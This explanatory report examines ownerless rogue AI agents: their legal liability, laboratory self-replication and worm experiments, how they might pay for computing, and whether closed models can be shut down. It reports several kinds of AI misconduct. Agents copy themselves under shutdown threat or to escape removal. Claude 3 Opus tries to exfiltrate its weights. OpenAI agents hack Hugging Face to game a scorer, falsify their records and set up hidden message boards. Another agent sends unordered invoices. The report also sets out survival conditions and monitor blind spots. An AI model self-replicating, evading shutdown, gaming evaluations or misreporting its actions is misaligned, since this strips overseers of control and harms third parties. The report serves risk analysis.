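A blacklist does not help an agent's victims. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that current law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties, so it cannot be liable for harm. Courts look for a responsible person or company instead. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and held the airline responsible. If an agent has no owner, a court has no such company to hold responsible.

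*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an "Orphan AI" in this position. Under existing rules, it could not found a corporation, because a corporation needs legal persons to oversee it. It might in theory form another kind of company with no members. The law could still make the orphan's "Parent" strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. That would be most useful against people who release agents deliberately. It would not help if the parent were dead or bankrupt, or if the police could not identify them.

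Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would let courts proceed against the agent itself. They borrow from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. The law treats the ship as a defendant for convenience, and nobody has to believe it is conscious. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

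Ship arrest works because a ship is valuable and has to come into port. An agent may own almost nothing, and a court that seizes one server does not seize the copies on others. *The Agent Economy* suggests requiring agents to carry liability insurance, which would at least pay victims when the agent can't. An insurer would also have a reason to refuse agents it considered dangerous, though the agents most likely to do harm are also the least likely to buy a policy.

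### Whether "inevitable" is an excuse

Some critics find this kind of forecast evasive. A month before Ball's essay, an article in The National Interest (2026) criticized OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident and asked why AI leaders "feign helplessness" about what they build. People had reduced the models' safety limits for the test, designed the sealed environment, and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. The article calls each of these a human decision that others could have reviewed and prevented. A reader commenting on Ball's essay similarly complained that people at AI companies keep calling the danger inevitable and saying they can only stop if someone else makes them.

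Ball thinks people may one day regard deliberate releases of ownerless agents as crimes or "at least grave sins". He apologises for having avoided the subject in public, which he did for fear of being called a doomer. Still, he spends far more of the essay on living with such agents than on the people who would create them, and he never proposes making it illegal now to release the agents.

Predicting a harm does not excuse it in law, and may make liability more likely. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a company can't defend itself by saying it did not know what a particular agent would do. California makes a related claim in a suit filed on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

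The forecast could also help bring about what it predicts. A government that believed it might not bother to restrict dangerous releases. Ball also thinks one could plausibly argue that developers should publish more open-weight models for self-defence, but this would give more people the means to create an ownerless agent. A government that thought such agents merely likely, rather than inevitable, would still have good reason to build his identity system, and it could also prosecute people who release such agents.

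## Can AI agents copy themselves and survive without help?

Ball's forecast depends on agents being able to keep themselves running, and he is not sure that today's systems can. Several groups have tested agents for self-replication, the ability to set up a working copy of themselves on another machine. By autumn 2026, agents had broken into machines, installed copies there and repeated the process from the new machines. They did this in laboratories, where they had been told to do it and researchers had prepared the targets.

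### Five stages of survival

To survive without help, an agent needs its weights, a machine that can run them and a working installation on that machine. It then has to avoid detection and replace the copies it loses when machines break or their owners clean them.

Getting the weights is the hardest stage of self-replication for a closed model, but an open-weight agent can simply download them. In some of the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents fetched the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it. An agent that loses its weights can therefore get them back as long as some website still hosts them.

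### From separate tasks to a complete chain

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests with separate tasks for obtaining resources, copying weights out of a system, installing them on new hardware and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The scoring is generous because it measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7% chance of completing a task on each attempt would score 52% on that task. The institute later reported that success on replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

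Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the whole copying process with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, which succeeded in 70% of attempts. But they had already given the agent access to the destination machine.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, Palisade Research required the agent to break into another computer before installing a copy there. In the main experiment, the agent ran on one simulated computer and its target was another, which hosted a website with a single security flaw. Palisade told it to break in, find login details and install a model there, along with the software that runs the model as an agent. Palisade counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

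| Model | Type | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
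| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A closed model could leave a working agent on a stranger's machine, but that agent would have only Qwen's abilities. Palisade included the closed models to estimate what open models will be able to do as they catch up.

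Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs, partly because it often refused. It succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it cooperated. Users of an open-weight model can train these refusals away.

On these easy targets, breaking in was often simpler than leaving a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it cooperated, but left a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, left a working copy in 29 of 36 runs.

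Palisade also tested whether the copies could make copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate, again excluding refusals, fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. In a separate demonstration, Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. Palisade then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

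The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored its login details where a real website rarely would. Palisade told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that machine had a powerful enough chip. The four-machine demonstration shows that distance is no obstacle to copying, but it does not show whether an agent could find three such machines on its own.

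The models that copied themselves were also fairly small. The Qwen models ran on one or two data-centre chips, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least eight of the newest. An agent built on K3.1 Pro would probably be better at breaking into computers but would have far fewer to move to.

### A week on an isolated network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an AI system spread for much longer. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip. They released it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, among other machines, all with common security weaknesses. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

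Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks used. WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, but many people had not installed the update. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. It exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. If one flaw were fixed, the worm could still look for another.

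Most machines on an ordinary network cannot run a capable language model. When the worm reached a weak machine, it installed only the program that carries out actions, which sent queries to a model on a captured machine with a graphics chip. So the worm could occupy many more machines than could run the model. But a defender who found and shut down the few machines running the model could presumably disable the rest, at least until the worm captured another machine with a graphics chip.

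Guan and colleagues planted the weaknesses themselves and wrote elaborate software to guide the model and supply knowledge it lacked. For safety, they did not give the worm a way to hide its activity. Their results are good evidence that a skilled person could build such a worm, but weak evidence that an ordinary agent could turn itself into one.

### Televisions and other cheap devices

If useful agents could run on household devices, they could copy themselves to far more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested such devices for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour. An agent this slow could take days to do work that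 a data-centre model finishes in minutes.

In a second test, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get an AI model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, reached all eight in four of five trials, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 is too large to run on a group of TV boxes like Anthropic's, so no model in the study was both skilled enough to spread and small enough to run on such devices.

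Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The forecast is plausible partly because small models did better when they left notes for their successors. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the agents, that the agents had been instructed to spread and that the target machines needed no password. Anthropic's paper concedes some of these points. It describes the results as an upper bound and states, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

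Saxton also tried a much smaller model at home, a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that takes up only 768 megabytes. He ran it on a cheap computer that already controlled part of his house. He gave it a list of three devices it could control, but it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model this small would be easy to move and hide, but it could hardly run a campaign of computer break-ins.

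### Escaping notice and replacing lost copies

None of these experiments shows that an agent can hide from people who are looking for it. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, 2026). Even the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. An agent that takes over a powerful chip also slows down the owner's work on that chip.

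Palisade replies that companies working with AI move large models all the time. It adds that its agents used several methods of transfer, so defenders could not look for just one. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median company takes ten days to discover an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. But that figure covers intrusions in general, many by people who knew how to hide.

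How quickly defenders find copies matters because a population of agents lasts only if each copy, on average, produces more than one successor before somebody removes it. Suppose a copy finds *f* suitable machines a day, succeeds in copying itself to a share *s* of them, and survives for *T* days. The average number of successors is:

R = f × s × T

If a copy survives for ten days, finds one suitable machine a day and succeeds a third of the time, R is about 3.3 and the population grows. At the 6% success rate Palisade measured on the third target, R is 0.6 and the population eventually dies out. If a copy succeeds a third of the time but finds only one suitable machine a month, R is about 0.1.

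These values of *f* are guesses. Palisade did not test how easily an agent could find suitable machines on the internet. It thinks the main obstacle is probably finding servers with powerful chips and weak enough security. A smaller model can run on more machines, which raises *f*, but is likely to fail more often, which lowers *s*. An agent with money could rent machines instead of breaking into them.

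If R is well above one, slow spread may not help defenders much. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a replicator on household devices would double in number every few days. At one doubling every three days, a single copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two, if it did not run out of devices. WannaCry spread much faster, but defenders would still have only weeks to deal with a slow AI worm, even if they noticed it early.

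| Stage | What agents have done in laboratories | Help they had |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Copied or downloaded them | None needed for a published model |
| Obtain a machine | Broken into prepared targets | Suitable machines, with known or planted weaknesses |
| Install a copy | Set up copies that worked and made further copies | Instructions to do so, and software to guide them |
| Escape notice | Not shown against active defenders | |
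| Recover from loss | Replaced a service that an automatic process was shutting down | Permission to start programs on a group of machines |

### Whether agents copy themselves unprompted

The success rates in Palisade's and Anthropic's experiments measure whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came closer to testing this. Researchers asked agents to keep an online service responsive as demand changed, and let them start programs on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. The instructions did not mention copying, but the service was the agent itself, so adding capacity meant starting more copies of it.

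Some models started far too many copies of themselves, while others stayed within their limits. Within a model family, larger models were more likely to replicate, but some very capable models never did so improperly. In some variants, researchers prohibited replication, but a threat of shutdown still led some models to attempt it. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half the models tested tried to replicate under similar pressures.

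The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder survival test. The researchers told each agent that its main mission was to keep its service available, while an automatic process kept reducing the number of running copies. The agent could escape only by setting up a separate service that the process did not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50%, but 14 of the 21 model variants never did. Many kept adding copies to the old service, where the process removed them again. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in 20% of runs and created too many copies in 80%.

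This is less alarming than it sounds because the agent's instructions were to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service available, and the researchers counted an escape as completing the task. An engineer given the same instructions might have done the same thing. Still, a company could easily give an agent such instructions without thinking about what they permit, so the tests show how ordinary work might lead an agent to copy itself. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

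Other experiments provoked copying more directly. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that several leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves when they learned they would be replaced. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models became much better at replicating.

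An agent currently seems unlikely to go rogue and copy itself without encouragement, but this may become more likely as companies train agents to pursue longer tasks. Someone who deliberately releases an agent can put that goal in the prompt, as Palisade did, so the only remaining obstacles are the limits of the agent's abilities.

### How strong the evidence is

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, judged that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible. A review published in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, was also cautious. It assessed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It examined whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole property and was likely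 to apply outside the experiment.

The review rated the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely either outcome is. Replication got the lower rating because the review included only two studies of it, with conflicting results. Models copied themselves successfully in Pan and colleagues' study, but models tested in RepliBench fell short on some of the necessary tasks.

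The review is less current than its October date suggests, because its search for studies ended in August 2025 and it assessed only models available by the middle of that year. It therefore excludes the experiments by Palisade, Guan and colleagues, and Anthropic. The review rates a property weakly plausible if that is the strongest rating any study earns and most of the evidence agrees. If the 2026 experiments earned the same rating as Pan and colleagues' study, replication would probably move up to weakly plausible.

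More realistic evidence would be hard to get. The review found no study that clearly applied to the real world, and it casts doubt on whether responsible researchers could produce one for the most dangerous abilities. A realistic test of survival would mean releasing a self-replicating agent on the internet and seeing whether anyone could stop it.

The February judgement should now be read more narrowly. Guan and colleagues' worm kept running and spreading for a week without human help, so sustained operation is feasible on a network full of weaknesses where the worm doesn't have to avoid detection. It is still unknown whether this is feasible on the open internet.

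### Cases outside the laboratory

No publicised incident amounts to what Sourbut calls full escape. In one of the closest, OpenAI's agents used more than a dozen outside websites, including those of universities, as hidden message boards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*. The agents did not copy themselves.

Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, after the company mistakenly left them with internet access. One model uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded and ran before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). The article does not suggest that the malware contained a copy of Claude.

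Anthropic found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its tests. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. Even a developer with a full record of what its model did can overlook a break-in for seven months. Nobody keeps such a record for all the copies of a downloaded model, so if an agent had already survived on its own for a while, quietly and without doing much damage, nobody might have noticed.

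## Can an AI agent pay for its own computing?

An ordinary computer virus costs almost nothing to run because it uses a little of each infected machine's power, and the owner pays for the electricity, usually without noticing. An agent built on a large model needs expensive chips for as long as it is working. It can steal time on them, as the worm did in Guan and colleagues' laboratory, or rent them. If it rents, it doesn't have to break into machines or hide from their owners, but it needs money every day to pay for the chips.

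### What makes an agent self-sovereign

*Self-Sovereign Agent* lists four properties an agent needs to keep running without a human sponsor. Operational independence means it works without anyone supervising it in real time. Resource autonomy means it obtains and spends enough money or computing to sustain itself. Persistence means it can move or copy itself to other machines, which makes it hard for any one company or government to shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its methods when circumstances change.

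The paper assumes that such an agent keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as surviving or earning a steady income. A developer might release one as an investment. In one arrangement the paper describes, each copy has its own wallet and pays the developer a "tax" once its balance passes a set amount.

Agents acquire these properties in stages, which the paper divides into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
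|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using accounts and computing that a person supplies | Ending the program or cancelling its passwords |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earn, hold and spend enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its machine or hosting account, however much money it has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent more machines and pass its keys, memory and instructions to copies there | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
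| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own strategy, tools and code, and undo changes that don't work | The same, against copies that adapt to countermeasures |

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue R over some period, such as a week, must at least cover its operating cost C:

E[R] ≥ C

The cost includes inference, rented computers, paid tools, transaction fees and work wasted on failed attempts. To reach level 3, copies must also start at a higher rate, *b*, than the rate *d* at which other people remove them:

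b > d

In April 2026 the paper acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, but called one a near-term possibility.

Even an agent with customers could have trouble opening a bank account, because banks ask for identity documents, as *The Agent Economy* points out. But any program can generate the keys that control a cryptocurrency wallet. Some services already sell inference for cryptocurrency, and a few companies rent out computers for it. An agent could therefore pay for its computing without a bank account if its customers also paid in cryptocurrency.

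### The daily bill

A leading open model such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro can run on one server with eight recent chips. Rent varies with the type of chip, the host and the length of the contract. At an assumed $4 an hour for each chip, running the server around the clock costs $768 a day, or about $280,000 a year. The daily cost would be $384 at $2 an hour and $1,152 at $6.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a test built from real freelance projects, gives some idea of how much work an agent would have to do to pay for its own computing. The median project was worth $200 and the average $632.60.

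| Computing | Cost per day | $200 projects needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rented chips | $768 | About four a day |
| Two rented chips | $192 | About one a day |
| One rented chip | $96 | About one every two days |
| A model costing $1 an hour | $24 | About one every eight days |
| Stolen chips | No rent | None, though other costs remain |

The Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiments needed only one or two chips. The developer MiniMax reports the $1 figure for its model M2.5 in some configurations, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes. An agent can also buy access to a model from a host and pay only for the text it processes. It then spends almost nothing while it waits for work, which makes it easier to keep running when it earns little. If it rents a whole server, several copies of the agent can share it, because the server can handle many requests at once.

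A cheaper model will probably also earn less, since it fails at more projects. An agent that steals computing pays no rent, but each copy lasts only until the machine's owner notices it. Stealing therefore makes it easier for the agent to cover its costs but harder to start copies faster than it loses them.

### What agents have earned so far

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. The index tests AI agents on 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the professional's. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a success rate of 2.5%, the best score when the index came out. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November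 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

Those models are all closed, so a rogue agent could use them only while the developer allowed it. Kimi K3.1 Pro does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on general tests, so it might succeed at about a fifth of the projects, but this is a guess.

An agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time would earn about $100 per attempt at an average project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, so at those rates it could easily have lost money, although it did not reach the limit on most projects. At a 41.3% success rate, an agent would earn about $261 per attempt. These sums assume, probably not quite correctly, that agents are as likely to succeed at expensive projects as at cheap ones, and that clients would pay an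 agent what they paid the professional. Even at the higher success rate, an agent would earn only $83 per attempt at a $200 project.

The index also leaves out a large part of freelancing. It excludes work that needs direct contact with clients, and agents receive their projects without having to win them. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tasks like these are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

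Agents have done badly when they had to find customers themselves. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing. Inference alone cost about $2,800, or more than $130 a day for each agent, even though most of them chose to be inactive for much of the time. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, also from Bottleneck Labs, describes an earlier test in which an agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent gained five users, brought in no new revenue and lost $447.

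Newer models did slightly better in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results came out in December 2026. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, mostly of energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. Astra sold nothing but lost the least because it spent little on advertising.

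Three days is a short time to judge a business, and many companies started by people also lose money in their first week. An AI agent has run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office for much longer. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs set it up, told Fortune (2026) that it was doing well after six months and that he now doubts humans could do much better. But this agent started with a good location and a building full of customers who were interested in AI.

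Simulated businesses are also easier for agents to run than real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run an imaginary vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,514.70. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came sixth, with less than $9,100. Even Astra's balance works out at about $43 a day, enough to pay for the $1-an-hour model but not for one rented chip.

Some agents with cryptocurrency wallets have made far more, though seldom by selling useful work. A 2025 BBC headline called Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a wallet and a social-media account, a "crypto millionaire". *Self-Sovereign Agent* finds that most such agents depend on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy because they are funny or fashionable. A change in a platform's rules can end that income, and interest will presumably fall as more agents issue coins. The paper also cites Luis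 Benavides, who reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day, which is just enough to run a model at $1 an hour.

None of these tests measures what an agent could earn from crime, which may matter most for a rogue agent. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. In Bottleneck Labs' test, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 came close to fraud. When it reached its limit on emails, it sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent trying to maximise its income may drift into spam or phishing because they pay better, even if its developer never intended this.

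### Starting copies faster than people remove them

An agent that covers its costs can still die out, even if the expected number of copies is growing. Suppose each copy starts an average of 0.12 new copies a day, and hosts or police remove each copy at a rate of 0.10 a day. On average, a copy then lasts ten days and starts 1.2 others. The expected number of copies grows by about 2% a day and doubles roughly every five weeks.

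Most lineages that begin with a single copy nevertheless disappear, because many copies go before they have started another. Let *q* be the probability that a lineage of one eventually dies out. With probability d/(b + d), someone removes the copy before it starts another. Otherwise there are now two copies, and the lineage dies out only if the descendants of both do, which has probability q². So:

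q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q²

When *b* is greater than *d*, the solution that applies is q = d/b, which here is 0.10/0.12, or 0.83. A lineage that starts with ten copies dies out only if all ten lines die out, and the probability of that is (0.10/0.12)^10, or 0.16.

| New copies per copy per day | Removals per copy per day | Chance of dying out from one copy | Chance of dying out from ten copies |
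|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.12 | 0.11 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.1% |

An agent that starts copies faster than people remove them can therefore survive for a long time, but its survival is not guaranteed. At these rates, an agent that escapes alone has poor odds, but if someone deliberately releases ten copies, the agent will probably survive. Defenders can reduce the agent's odds without finding every copy quickly, since raising the removal rate from 0.10 to 0.11 more than doubles the chance that ten copies die out.

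This model, a birth-death process, assumes that the rates are constant and the same for every copy, that what happens to one copy does not affect the others, and that there is no limit on how many machines or customers the copies can find. Real copies might share a host, a wallet or a recognisable habit, so defenders who found one could find many. If there were even a small, constant chance each day of an event that removed every copy at once, the lineage would eventually die out at any rate of copying, though it might last for years first. But copies that learned from each takedown could lower the removal rate.

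Copying also costs money. Suppose an agent on an eight-chip server, which rents for $768 a day, gives each new copy a week's rent, $5,376. At 0.12 new copies a day, this adds an average of $645 a day, so the agent has to earn about $1,400 a day to cover both. An agent using the $1-an-hour model would need only about $44 a day. Cheap models are therefore much more likely to multiply this way, as long as they are good enough to find paid work.

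### How much of the world's computing they could get

A few surviving copies would be much less powerful than a population with a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Such a population could do research and compete with large companies.

Rogue agents could plausibly at least get hold of many chips. Gaming cards and data-centre chips are already spread around the world, and nobody tracks most of them. Some companies rent out eight-chip servers with little or no check on the customer's identity. An agent could also pay people to buy chips in shops or to set up a sham AI start-up that orders them. Agents can already hire people for physical tasks through the website RentaHuman. If rich countries tightened their rules, others might keep looser ones to attract business. Copies of an agent could also split into dozens of groups with separate hosts and security practices, so that finding one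 group would not expose the rest. Police have struggled to eliminate human hacking networks organised this way.

Growth would make the agents easier to notice. Ten thousand copies on separate eight-chip servers would need 80,000 chips, which would cost about $2.8 billion a year at $4 per chip per hour. Suppliers and tax authorities would very likely notice an operation that size.

Competition is a further obstacle. Any company can download the same model and rent the same chips, and it can also open a bank account, sue customers who don't pay, and operate openly. A rogue agent's advantages are that it has no shareholders to pay and can break the law. Large AI developers also have better models and can order new chips in bulk directly from the manufacturers. Unless crime is extremely profitable for agents, or governments ignore them for a long time, rogue agents will probably remain a small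 share of the market.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* replies that even rare agents could matter, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) did. Whether they do depends on what a few copies can accomplish. An agent could help someone make a biological weapon while running on one server, but it would need an enormous number of chips to try to outdo the leading AI companies at research.

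The agents' share also depends on whether states halt the training of more capable models, as Barnett and Scher propose. Rogue agents would not obey the halt and might slowly catch up by improving themselves. A coalition strong enough to enforce the halt could presumably keep the agents out of large data centres too, but it would have more trouble keeping them off the small servers that Barnett and Scher's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

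## Can closed AI models really be shut down?

People who favour central oversight see closed models as having an advantage because the developer can withdraw one that misbehaves. That helps only if somebody notices the misbehaviour and is willing to act. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models within hours of receiving a government letter, but in July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company for six days without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

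### Seven hundred agents and no alarm

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An unreleased prototype led the effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. About 700 agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), although early reports suggested one or two.

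The higher figure comes from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risk. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and later confirmed the figure. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up without permission.

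The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without properly solving its problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. To fool the scorer, they also altered the records of what they had done. False records can also mislead the people who would have to decide on a shutdown.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
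|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the attack began |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack began |
| 11–13 July | The attack reached its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
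| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |

Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model in its defence, disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. The attack peaked a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI cannot have ended the peak by deliberately shutting them down. Neither Forlini nor the Washington Examiner describes what stopped the agents.

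OpenAI could still have stopped all 700 at any time because, as Dean Ball points out, their weights stayed on its machines. The off switch would probably have worked, but nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

### Faster alarms

After the attack, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and further restricted the models' internet access. It also began monitoring agents' tool use and written reasoning more closely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the new procedure, in which an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

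This rule makes stopping the default, so a responder who is unsure has to pause the agents. OpenAI wants to go further and build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not wait for a person. False alarms will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but if a company sets the threshold high to avoid them, it will miss more real attacks.

Half an hour is fast compared with the July attack, in which hundreds of agents joined within hours after one found a way to get data out of Hugging Face. The quickest copies in Palisade's replication experiments took about as long to set up. But the half hour starts only when the monitor raises an alert. OpenAI says its current system would have called the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this attack, and the next one may look different.

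Anthropic designed 40 simulated attacks and tested its own monitor on each one ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. If it had an even chance of catching an attack in each trial, it would miss that attack all ten times only about once in a thousand, so bad luck does not explain the 20 misses. The monitor seems unable to recognise certain kinds of attack, and watching an agent for longer or watching more agents may not help catch them. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several weaknesses the company had not known about, some of which it has fixed.

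A company that uses agents built on somebody else's model can have its own off switch. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or everything running under a company's account. It blocks the passwords and other credentials the agents need. The model stays available to other customers, and the switch works only on agents that depend on credentials the operator controls.

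### Stolen weights and scattered copies

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer can shut down its own copies but not the thief's. The thief then has the weights, just like someone who downloads an open-weight model, and may publish them.

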